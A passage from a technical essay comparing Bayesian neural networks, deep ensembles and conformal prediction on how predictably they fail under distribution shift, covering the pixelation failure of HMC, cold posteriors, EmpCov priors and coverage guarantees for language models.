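| Sørensen and colleagues | Laplace, SWAG, variational methods, SGLD | None | New laboratories, genotypes and species |

The HMC runs give a rough idea of how closely some of these methods might approximate Bayesian inference. On CIFAR-10, SGLD and the deep ensemble matched HMC's labels about equally often, and both did so more often than variational inference. If that also holds for sleep recordings, the ensemble's better results there would show one approximation to Bayesian inference outperforming others, rather than a heuristic outperforming Bayesian inference.

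However, approximating the posterior more closely did not make a method more robust in those runs. On corrupted images, a version of SGLD with momentum and a repeating learning-rate schedule matched HMC's labels more often than plain SGLD did (80.9 per cent versus 78.0) but was less accurate (76.4 per cent versus 78.8). We therefore can't assume that MultiSWAG's good results on sleep data come from a better approximation of the posterior.

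Sørensen and colleagues chose the prior, the SGLD step size and the starting width for variational inference by macro F1 on validation data. This is sensible engineering, but it selects for good predictions rather than an accurate posterior. Testing the principled method directly would require running HMC on the sleep data. That would probably take even more compute than the CIFAR-10 runs, because every step would need a pass through 3.5 million windows.

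There are also few natural shifts. The five groups of animals contain 50 recordings in all, and two of the groups come from the same laboratory. Because species, equipment and labelling practice changed together, the researchers could not tell which one caused a drop in performance. Even with five independent laboratories, a method that fails badly in 20% of laboratories would pass in all five about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

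## Whether Bayesian networks fail more predictably

On corrupted images, the HMC network lost its lead over the deep ensemble. That would matter less if its users could tell in advance when it would fail. "Predictable" can mean three things here, and each needs its own evidence:

- A failure is *foreseen* if someone derives it from theory before a test reveals it. The developer can then fix the system before anyone relies on it.
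- A failure is *explained* if the derivation comes afterwards, which helps with the next version.
- A failure is *signalled* if the model reports high uncertainty on the inputs it gets wrong. A person can then take over, even if nobody knows the cause.

### A failure that surprised its discoverers

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) analyses the clearest case. Pixelating a photograph makes it blocky, but people can still recognise what it shows. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC network labelled 44 per cent correctly and the MAP solution 69 per cent, although HMC was more accurate on ordinary images.

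In the original HMC paper, Izmailov and colleagues called the poor results under shift surprising. According to the follow-up, they were surprising because accuracy under shift usually tracks ordinary accuracy, and because several approximate Bayesian methods had beaten the MAP solution under shift, which suggested that a closer approximation would do better still. Izmailov and colleagues had guessed that "cold" posteriors, which concentrate on the most probable weights, might help. In the follow-up, cold posteriors improved performance on some kinds of noise, worsened it on other corruptions and changed the average little.

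Explaining the failure takes little more than Bayes' rule. Researchers have run HMC on neural networks since the 1990s, but no one had worked out that the theory implied this failure.

### Weights that the data leave free

Take a pixel that is black, with value 0, in every training image. A neuron $j$ in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

$$z_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i x^i w_{ij}+b_j\Big),$$

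where $x^i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $b_j$ is a constant and $\phi$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $v$ be the neuron's weight for the black pixel and $W'$ all the other weights. In training, the network always multiplies $v$ by zero, so $v$ has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $v$ as independent of the other weights, then

$$p(v,W'\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid W')\,p(W')}{p(D)}\;p(v)=p(W'\mid D)\,p(v).$$

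The posterior of $v$ is the same as its prior, so each posterior sample has a random value of $v$. MAP training picks the most probable value, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior. If the pixel lights up after deployment, it doesn't affect the MAP network's output, but each network in the Bayesian average multiplies it by a random number.

Suppose all the training photographs have a black border, and $k$ border pixels in a new photograph have the value 1. The rest of the image gives a ReLU neuron an input of 1. Each weight's prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The random weights on these $k$ pixels then add an input with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{k}$.

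| Lit pixels | Standard deviation of added input | Chance that the neuron outputs zero | Average output, Bayesian | Output, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | almost none | 1.00 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 16% | 1.08 | 1 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 31% | 1.40 | 1 |

In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel in the average, so the mean prediction would equal the MAP prediction and only the uncertainty would grow, as a user would want. ReLU cuts off negative values, so the contributions don't cancel. Izmailov and colleagues also proved, for ReLU networks with bounded weights, that a bright enough pixel can make a sampled network's label depend only on its random weights, regardless of the rest of the image.

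### From black pixels to linear dependencies

Developers can easily remove pixels that are always black. The same problem arises, however, with any weighted sum of the inputs that stays constant in training. If $\sum_i c_i x^i=c_0$ for every training example, with the $c_i$ and $c_0$ scaled so that their squares add up to 1, then the matching combination of weights,

$$\sum_i c_i w_{ij}-c_0 b_j,$$

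keeps its prior distribution, while MAP training sets it to zero. This result requires independent Gaussian priors of equal width on the first layer.

Suppose two pixels are always equal in training. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, say 0.6. The MAP solution splits this sum into 0.3 and 0.3, but a posterior sample might have 0.4 and 0.2. When both pixels are 1, both networks compute 0.6. If the pixels are 2 and 0 after training, the MAP network still computes 0.6, but the sampled one computes 0.8.

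The network that scored 44 per cent was convolutional. It slides small filters across the image, so no weight belongs to one pixel, and a black border alone does not necessarily cause problems. The relevant dependencies are between pixels within a filter-sized patch. Noise breaks them, but shifting the whole image sideways does not, and convolutional Bayesian networks did cope well with shifted digits. The effect of pixelation is less clear, because it makes some neighbouring pixels more alike but also creates sharp edges. The researchers traced the mechanism in smaller networks and expected it to apply to the larger one, so the explanation of the 44 per cent score is partly an extrapolation.

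They also tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits, first along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least and then along the 50 in which they vary most. As the derivation implies, the MAP network was robust to noise along the low-variance directions and the Bayesian average was not. Along the high-variance directions, the two were about equally robust. The reasoning also suggested that Bayesian networks would do badly with very little training data, because a few examples leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC scored 53.4 per cent and MAP 66.4. With 1,000, they scored 90.3 and 90.2. These predictions were successful, but the team already knew about the original failure when it made them.

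The derivation also explains why a cruder Bayesian method can be safer. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight cannot represent a posterior in which the sum of two weights is known but their difference is not, so it makes both weights fairly certain. This removes most of the randomness in their difference. The table gives the percentage accuracy of fully connected networks trained on MNIST.

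| Method | Ordinary digits | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Variational inference | 97.9 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

Variational inference does better than HMC here partly because it approximates the posterior poorly. It should still fail on a pixel that is always black, because it can match a single weight's prior exactly.

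### How far the repaired priors helped

If the prior causes the failure, a different prior might prevent it. Izmailov and colleagues first tried priors that allow occasional large weights, but none of them closed the gap. With one of these priors, a convolutional network was no more accurate than chance on brightened and foggy digits, while an ensemble stayed above 90 per cent.

The EmpCov prior, designed from this derivation, gives the first layer's weights the distribution $\mathcal N(0,\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the training data do not vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. If this lowered the weights' standard deviation in the black-border example from 0.1 to 0.001, 400 lit pixels would add an input with a standard deviation of 0.02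 instead of 2.

EmpCov made fully connected Bayesian networks on MNIST and convolutional ones on CIFAR-10 competitive with deep ensembles, although the CIFAR-10 network was still less accurate than MAP on images with altered contrast. For convolutional networks on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, but barely helped with brightness or fog.

Changes in brightness can cause errors for a separate reason. Brightening an image by a constant $c$ shifts a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. If the weights add up to −0.5 and $c$ is 1.44, roughly the average shift in the brightness test, every output falls by 0.72, and ReLU may turn many of them to zero. A second prior, SumFilter, keeps these sums small. It greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog, but not under Gaussian noise.

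EmpCov can also do harm. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct label during training but not afterwards. Those pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights, which lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent. The researchers used this explanation to devise targeted repairs, which a benchmark score alone would not have let them do. But a developer who uses these priors still has to guess which kind of distribution shift the network will face.

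### Cold posteriors

A year before the pixelation result, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that Bayesian networks could also do badly on ordinary test data. They changed the posterior by a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the Bayesian posterior. A lower temperature concentrates the distribution on the most probable settings, as if each training example counted $1/T$ times and the prior were correspondingly sharper. If two settings have posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06.

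If the data really come from the assumed prior and likelihood, a temperature of $T=1$ gives the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. On CIFAR-10 and film reviews, however, the $T=1$ posterior predicted worse than ordinary training, and lowering the temperature improved its predictions, which is known as the cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, even $T=0.0001$ beat both $T=1$ and a single ordinary network. Before anyone had explained the problem, several teams were already compensating for it with low temperatures, one of them through a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

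Bayesian theory narrowed the search for a cause of the cold posterior effect to the prior, the likelihood and the approximation. Wenzel and colleagues ruled out several sampling errors and suspected the prior, because a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect.

Data augmentation was the next proposed cause of the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues saw little sign of the effect in their HMC runs, which did not use augmentation, and *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that changing the temperature can approximate the correct posterior when the data are augmented. This cannot fully explain the effect, because it persisted when Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built augmentation into the model properly in *Data augmentation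 in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*. Noci (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, showed that augmentation, a bad prior or selective curation of the data can each produce the effect alone, and expected no simple fix.

Later work looked for what the causes have in common. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect arises only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data too loosely. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) adds a second cause, which is that the model overestimates the noise in the training labels.

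Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, found a cause that needs no fault in the prior or the likelihood. They studied linear regression, where the exact posterior is available, and compared it with variational inference that treats the weights as independent. Take a model with two weights, prior variance 1 and noise variance 1. Half of the ten training inputs are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1). The formulas then give these variances for the prediction, leaving out the noise:

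| New input | Exact posterior | Variational inference | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.52 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.182 | 11 |

The approximation is too uncertain on familiar inputs and far too certain on unfamiliar ones. Cooling the posterior, with a temperature below 1, reduces the first error but worsens the second. At a temperature of 0.52, the variance at the unfamiliar input (1, −1) falls to 0.095, when it should be 2. Odgers and colleagues proved that this kind of variational inference overstates the average variance at the training inputs whenever the prior has equal variance in all directions. They also found that warming the posterior, with a temperature above 1, improved predictions on out-of-distribution data.

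*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested four families of priors with several approximations on three image datasets. The choice of approximation usually mattered more than the choice of prior. Variational inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Cheng and colleagues advise developers to choose the approximation and tune the temperature on validation data before spending much time on simple priors. That advice is reasonable for ordinary accuracy, but the linear example suggests that following it could also weaken the warning on unfamiliar inputs.

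Six years of work have produced several good partial explanations, but a developer still cannot calculate the best temperature for a new network and has to find it by testing, as with a heuristic.

### Why exact inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs

A warning at run time could make up for being unable to predict failures in advance, and many researchers have expected Bayesian networks to provide one. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayesian inference does not guarantee one. If a model has only two hypotheses, and they make different predictions for every input, a little data can show which one is right. Epistemic uncertainty then disappears everywhere, including far from the data.

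Whether uncertainty grows away from the data depends on the prior over functions. Suppose a learner sees one noise-free training point, at $x=1$. Under one common prior, a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, nearby inputs have similar outputs and distant ones are almost unrelated. With variance 1 and length scale 1, the posterior variance is

$$1-e^{-(x-1)^2},$$

which is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at $x=2$ and almost 1 at $x=4$. Under a prior that allows only straight lines through the origin, the same point fixes the slope, so the variance is 0 for every $x$. Both calculations are exact Bayesian inference, but only the first flags unfamiliar inputs.

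Common neural networks do not reliably behave like the first prior. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide ReLU networks, for which exact inference is possible, and found that uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data. HMC gave similar patterns for small networks of finite width. In one experiment, the same network fitted the data well under two different weight priors, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them.

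A prior that improves predictions can make a model's uncertainty less useful as a warning of failure. When the true function was periodic, a model with a periodic prior had about half the test error of one with a squared exponential prior (0.014 against 0.029). But it was also confident far outside the training data, because it assumed that the pattern continued. That confidence is an advantage if the assumption is right, but otherwise the model can be wrong without showing high uncertainty.

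The uncertainty signal was also poor under pixelation. In the paper's smaller CIFAR-10 network, the Bayesian average was less accurate than MAP on the most heavily pixelated images, and its log-likelihood and calibration were also worse.

Bayesian uncertainty can still help with detection, where HMC slightly beat the ensemble. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four from ordinary networks after training on at most 5,000 images. The Bayesian scores did better than their ordinary counterparts on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But these are test results, the same kind of evidence that supports an ensemble. D'Angelo and Henning suggest also generating inputs on which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data.

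### Uncertainty that shrinks as models grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) measured epistemic uncertainty in ensembles of ten networks and in networks with Monte Carlo dropout, at many combinations of network size and training-set size. On MNIST, it fell as the networks grew, although it should have risen because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed for large networks with little data, where it should have been highest. It was worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images in that case, and also for small networks with a lot of data. Fellaji and Pennerath describe this as a problem with Bayesian networks, but they did not test Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the problem may come from the ensemble and dropout approximations.

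Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation. Suppose a developer sorts many trained networks into groups, averages the predictions in each group and measures how much the groups disagree. If single networks' predictions have a variance of 0.09, the averages of groups of nine have a variance of 0.01. As the groups get larger, their disagreement approaches zero, although the individual networks are as diverse as before. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew, they gradually became worse at detecting photographs of house numbers.

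Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work like an ensemble of smaller networks, because its layers average over many units. In support, he extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network and found that they disagreed with each other almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. He notes other possible explanations, including the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which different random starts can lead to the same predictions.

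Uncertainty can fall without making detection worse. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, wider networks disagreed less, but their AUROC, which depends only on ranking, improved slightly. A fixed alarm threshold is more fragile, because an alarm set for a small model may rarely go off after a developer replaces that model with a wider one.

### A prior that depends on the new input

In a standard Bayesian network, a new input has no effect on the posterior over the weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, proposed a prior that changes with each new input $x^*$. For two possible labels, if a weight setting $\theta$ gives the first label a probability of $p_i$ on training input $i$ and $p^*$ on the new one, then

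$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)\;\propto\;p^*(1-p^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The product $p^*(1-p^*)$ is 0.25 when $p^*$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the new input favours a setting that predicts 0.5 over one that predicts 0.99 by a factor of about 25. Because the training labels still count against settings that fit them badly, the effect should be strongest where the training data provide little information.

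Slavutsky and Blei illustrate the idea with a feature that stays constant in training but varies in use, as in the black-pixel problem. EmpCov makes the network ignore such a feature, so its prediction stays stable, whereas the adaptive prior allows that the feature may be important, so the prediction becomes less certain. The training data cannot show which response is better. Ignoring a lit border pixel is right if it is camera noise, but uncertainty is better if the pixel is part of a tumour that no training scan showed at the edge.

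In practice, Slavutsky and Blei's method approximates the posterior of only the last layer and learns to adapt from small random resamples of the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under distribution shift on artificial and real data. However, a pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every resample, so resampling alone cannot prepare the method for images where that pixel is not black.

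### Whether the failures of ensembles have explanations too

The black-pixel derivation also covers ensembles, because each member approximates a MAP solution and so ignores directions that the training data leave unconstrained. But this depends on how the developer trains them. The likelihood doesn't depend on the weight of a black pixel, so without a penalty on large weights, that weight stays at its random starting value. Ordinary networks still do well without the penalty because developers usually start with small weights. When Izmailov and colleagues removed the penalty and drew the starting weights from wider ranges, accuracy fell under most corruptions. An ensemble with large starting weights and no penalty would therefore have much the same weakness as the HMC network.

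Kirsch's argument about averaging and the work of Dern and colleagues on model capacity each also offer a reason why an ensemble's disagreement might fade as its members get larger. Neither explanation requires the ensemble to be Bayesian.

Bayesian networks have no clear advantage in explaining failures after the fact. Their prior is written down, however, so a researcher can inspect and change it. An ensemble depends on similar choices, such as the range of the starting weights, but these are often software defaults that researchers don't think of as assumptions. The evidence that failures can be predicted is weak for both methods, because researchers mostly derived the failures after seeing them.

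### An experiment with registered predictions

A fair test would require researchers to publish their predictions before anyone trained a network. The black-pixel derivation suggests a quantity they could calculate from the training inputs and a description of the shift. Let $\delta$ be the change that the shift makes to an input, and let $P$ project it onto the directions in which the training data do not vary. The random weights then disturb a first-layer neuron with a variance of

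$$V=s^2\,\mathbb E\,\|P\delta\|^2.$$

For an HMC network, $s^2$ is the prior variance. For an ensemble, it is the variance left over from the starting weights along those directions after training. In the black-border example with 100 lit pixels, $V$ is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for HMC and close to zero for a well-regularised ensemble. For convolutional networks, the researchers would use patches instead of whole images.

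The experiment could run as follows:

1. An independent group collects about 20 shifts from fields that earlier studies have not used, such as scans from new machines or recordings from new sensors. It releases the training inputs and a description of each shift, but keeps the shifted test data secret.
2. Theorists register, for each shift, which method will be more accurate and by how much. They do this for HMC, a single MAP network and ensembles with small and large starting weights.
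3. They also register how many of each method's errors its uncertainty will catch, using an alarm threshold that 5 per cent of ordinary inputs exceed.
4. Other forecasters make the same predictions from ordinary test accuracy alone, which gives the theory a simple rival to beat.
5. The group trains the networks, checks that HMC has converged and scores all the forecasts.

Someone guessing at random which of two methods would do better on each of 20 shifts would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. The shifts would have to differ substantially from one another, since five kinds of noise would mostly test the same prediction five times. The computation would be manageable for small networks. Izmailov and colleagues needed 1.5 to 3 hours on eight processors for each HMC run, and roughly 1,600 processor-hours for about 100 runs.

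Bayesian networks would have a safety advantage over ensembles if the theorists forecast their failures clearly better, or if their alarms caught more of their errors. If $V$ predicted the failures of both methods equally well, the useful part of the theory would be its analysis of what the training data leave undetermined, which a developer could apply to an ensemble without computing a posterior. The results so far make this outcome more likely, because the same derivation explains why HMC failed and why small starting weights protect an ensemble.

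## Conformal prediction and the condition its guarantee needs

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. Its guarantee depends on one condition, exchangeability, whereas Bayesian neural networks need a prior over millions of weights. The guarantee also covers the procedure people use in practice. Conformal prediction is therefore a better test than Bayesian neural networks of whether formal justification adds assurance.

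### From held-out scores to a set of labels

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained network and $n$ labelled examples that played no part in its training. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the network gives the label.
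2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the $n$ held-out examples. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these scores, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, return every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog", the user sees "cat or fox". With only eight examples, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, a finite threshold requires at least 999 examples.

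Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof. Add the score of the new input's true label to the 99 held-out scores. If all 100 examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. Without ties, this happens with a probability of 90/100, and ties can only raise the figure. For any $n$, and with no ties for the upper limit,

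$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{the set contains the true label})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Even a network that guessed at random would reach 90 per cent coverage, but its sets would contain most of the labels. A better network gives smaller sets at the same coverage.

### An average over cases

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over both inputs and possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage a particular developer gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which falls to about 1 point with 999.

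Average coverage can hide much larger differences between groups of inputs. Suppose nine in ten photographs are taken in daylight and the rest at night. If the sets contain the true label for 94 per cent of the daylight photographs and 54 per cent of the night ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90 per cent. The guarantee holds, but someone who works at night gets a set containing the true label only about half the time.

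Dabah and Tirer found gaps of this kind on ImageNet. Overall coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90 per cent target, but in the 5 per cent of classes with the largest deviations, coverage differed from the target by 14 to 25 points on average. Most of these deviations must be shortfalls, since coverage can exceed the target by at most 10 points. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data in which three methods had overall coverage near 90 per cent, but covered 95 to 97 per cent of easy cases and 73 to 79 per cent of the others.

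A developer who can identify the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, given enough labelled examples of each. There is no similar remedy for single inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues say that requiring 90 per cent coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, is far too strong a demand.

### Temperature scaling as the cheap rival

Like conformal prediction, temperature scaling fits one number to held-out data, but no theorem limits how wrong the resulting probabilities may be.

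Temperature scaling works well on in-distribution data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it cut the expected calibration error of four ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 from 3.5–4.6 per cent to 1.1–1.8 per cent. A developer who only needs sensible probabilities on familiar data can get them this way with little effort.

The heuristic also has a condition, though people state it less often. Guo and colleagues wrote in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that they assumed the training, validation and test data came from the same distribution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images and fitted the temperature on clear images. Under moderately heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 40.0 per cent before scaling and 40.3 per cent after. Replacing the network's last layer with an approximate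 Gaussian process, a more principled method, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

The errors can be larger still. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), networks trained on ImageNet photographs had calibration errors above 55 per cent on sketches of the same kinds of object. A correction designed for covariate shift often reduced the error to below 15 per cent. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods for estimating uncertainty on three artificial datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated in-distribution, but none of the four that used neural networks consistently gave higher uncertainty estimates far from the training data.

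Developers can combine temperature scaling with conformal prediction, and the coverage guarantee holds at any temperature they fix beforehand, but the prediction sets may change a great deal. Dabah and Tirer tested a score that adds up the labels' probabilities, from the most probable label down to the one in question. For one network on CIFAR-100, calibrating the probabilities with temperature scaling increased the average set size from 5.31 labels to 9.14. It also made coverage more even across classes, reducing the coverage gap in the worst classes from 12.6 to 9.0 points.

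### Reweighting for a known covariate shift

If the camera in the earlier example moves to a place where half the photographs show night scenes, coverage falls to (94 + 54)/2 = 74 per cent. Neither group has become harder, but the average falls because night scenes now make up a larger share of the photographs.

Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee when the change in the inputs is known. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the calibration inputs and $\tilde p(x)$ that of the new ones. Each held-out score gets the weight

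$$w(x)=\frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)},$$

and the new input contributes its own weight at an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches a share $1-\alpha$ of the total. In the example, daylight photographs get a weight of 0.5/0.9 and night photographs 0.5/0.1, so a night photograph counts nine times as much. Relying on fewer examples makes the threshold less stable. By a common rule of thumb, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 90 daylight and 10 night photographs are worth only 36 unweighted ones.

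They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, with five input variables, and created a shift by resampling. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 per cent of unshifted cases and 82.2 per cent of shifted ones. Using the true weights raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8 per cent. Using weights estimated by a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones raised it to 91.0 per cent.

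*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, states that such reweighting requires the change to be purely a covariate shift and the old data to cover every kind of input in the new data. For example, if the calibration set had no night photographs, no weights could correct for night photographs in the new data.

The weights are also hard to estimate outside small problems. In tests on predicting the toxicity and activity of chemicals, *KMM-CP* (2026) found that ordinary conformal prediction systematically fell below its target coverage under covariate shift, and that standard ways of estimating the weights corrected only part of the shortfall. Estimation is even harder for text, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the density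 ratio reliably for prompts. A new prompt may also get so much weight that the prediction set has to include every answer.

### A bound for shifts of unknown form

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage can fall when nobody knows how the data have changed. They measured the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the distribution of calibration example $i$ and that of the new example. If the examples are independent and the developer fixes their weights $w_i$ in advance, between 0 and 1, then

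$$P(\text{covered})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\,d_i.$$

Equal weights of 1 give ordinary conformal prediction, so the result also bounds how much coverage the standard method can lose. When all the calibration examples come from one distribution at distance $d$ from the new example's distribution, a shorter argument removes the factor of two. Replacing one distribution with the other changes the probability of any event, including a missed label, by at most $d$.

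For the camera, $d$ is 0.4, because the share of night scenes rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The bound is then 90 − 40 = 50 per cent, while actual coverage is 74 per cent. Barber and colleagues point out that only the distance between the scores matters, which may be much smaller than the distance between the inputs. A change in the inputs that affects neither the network's outputs nor its errors therefore doesn't reduce coverage. In the camera example, the distance between the scores could be as low as 0.16, which would make the bound 74 per cent, equal to the actual coverage.

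The bound is most useful for gradual drift. If the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per step and each example gets $\rho$ times the weight of the one after it, coverage falls by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the maximum loss is 2 percentage points.

Barber and colleagues tried these weights on two and a half years of data about electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 per cent of cases against a target of 90. When they shuffled the same data, which makes the examples exchangeable, it covered 89.9 per cent, so the order of the data explains the shortfall. With $\rho = 0.99$, coverage on the original data rose to 89.0 per cent and the intervals became about 7 per cent wider. They reused that value of $\rho$ from their simulations rather than calculating it from the drift in the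 market, so this repair of a principled method was partly heuristic.

A shift in the scores matters much more when the target failure rate is small. If a developer sets $\alpha$ at 0.1 per cent and the scores shift by a distance of just 0.01, the bound allows a failure rate of 1.1 per cent, eleven times the target. The bound is therefore least reassuring for systems whose failures are very harmful, because they need small failure rates.

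### Coverage of language models in use

Lin and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on multiple-choice exam questions by calibrating 16 open language models on one subject and testing them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs for which coverage was well below the 90 per cent target, and for several models more than half the pairs missed it. Their method converts each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new subject. This raised the median coverage of every model but made the prediction sets modestly larger. The method needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject, and its guarantee still depends on an unknown distance between score distributions.

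*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested conformal prediction on detecting false statements by language models. The standard version roughly met its target on average, but its results varied more between test populations than those of an adaptive version.

Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same but the model is run differently. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights in eight small models. Operators often reduce precision to save memory. The table shows average coverage at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, against a target of 90 per cent.

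| Questions | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 |

An engineer who changes a model's temperature after calibration, perhaps to improve its confidence estimates, can void the guarantee without changing the data or the weights. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.2 and the only alternative 0.8. If an answer's score is one minus its probability, the true answer scores 0.8, and a threshold of 0.85 includes it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces its probability to about 0.06 and raises its score to about 0.94, so the same threshold excludes it.

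The size of the effect was hard to predict. When Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the precision and averaged over the temperatures in use, the worst coverage on DBpedia-14 was 22 per cent for one model and 89 per cent for another. They found no ordering of the settings that a developer could use to identify dangerous changes. But a developer who can list the possible settings can calibrate under each one and use the largest threshold, which provably guarantees the target coverage for every setting on the list. This restored coverage in nearly all their tests but made the prediction sets larger.

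### Whether the bound helps when nobody knows the size of the shift

*C-GRPO* (2026) compares a bound of this kind with measured results. A language model was trained and calibrated on school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88 per cent, and then tested on questions from other fields. Coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum in every field, and well above it even on very hard science questions. The bound was therefore correct but pessimistic, and a developer who relied on it might reject a system that works.

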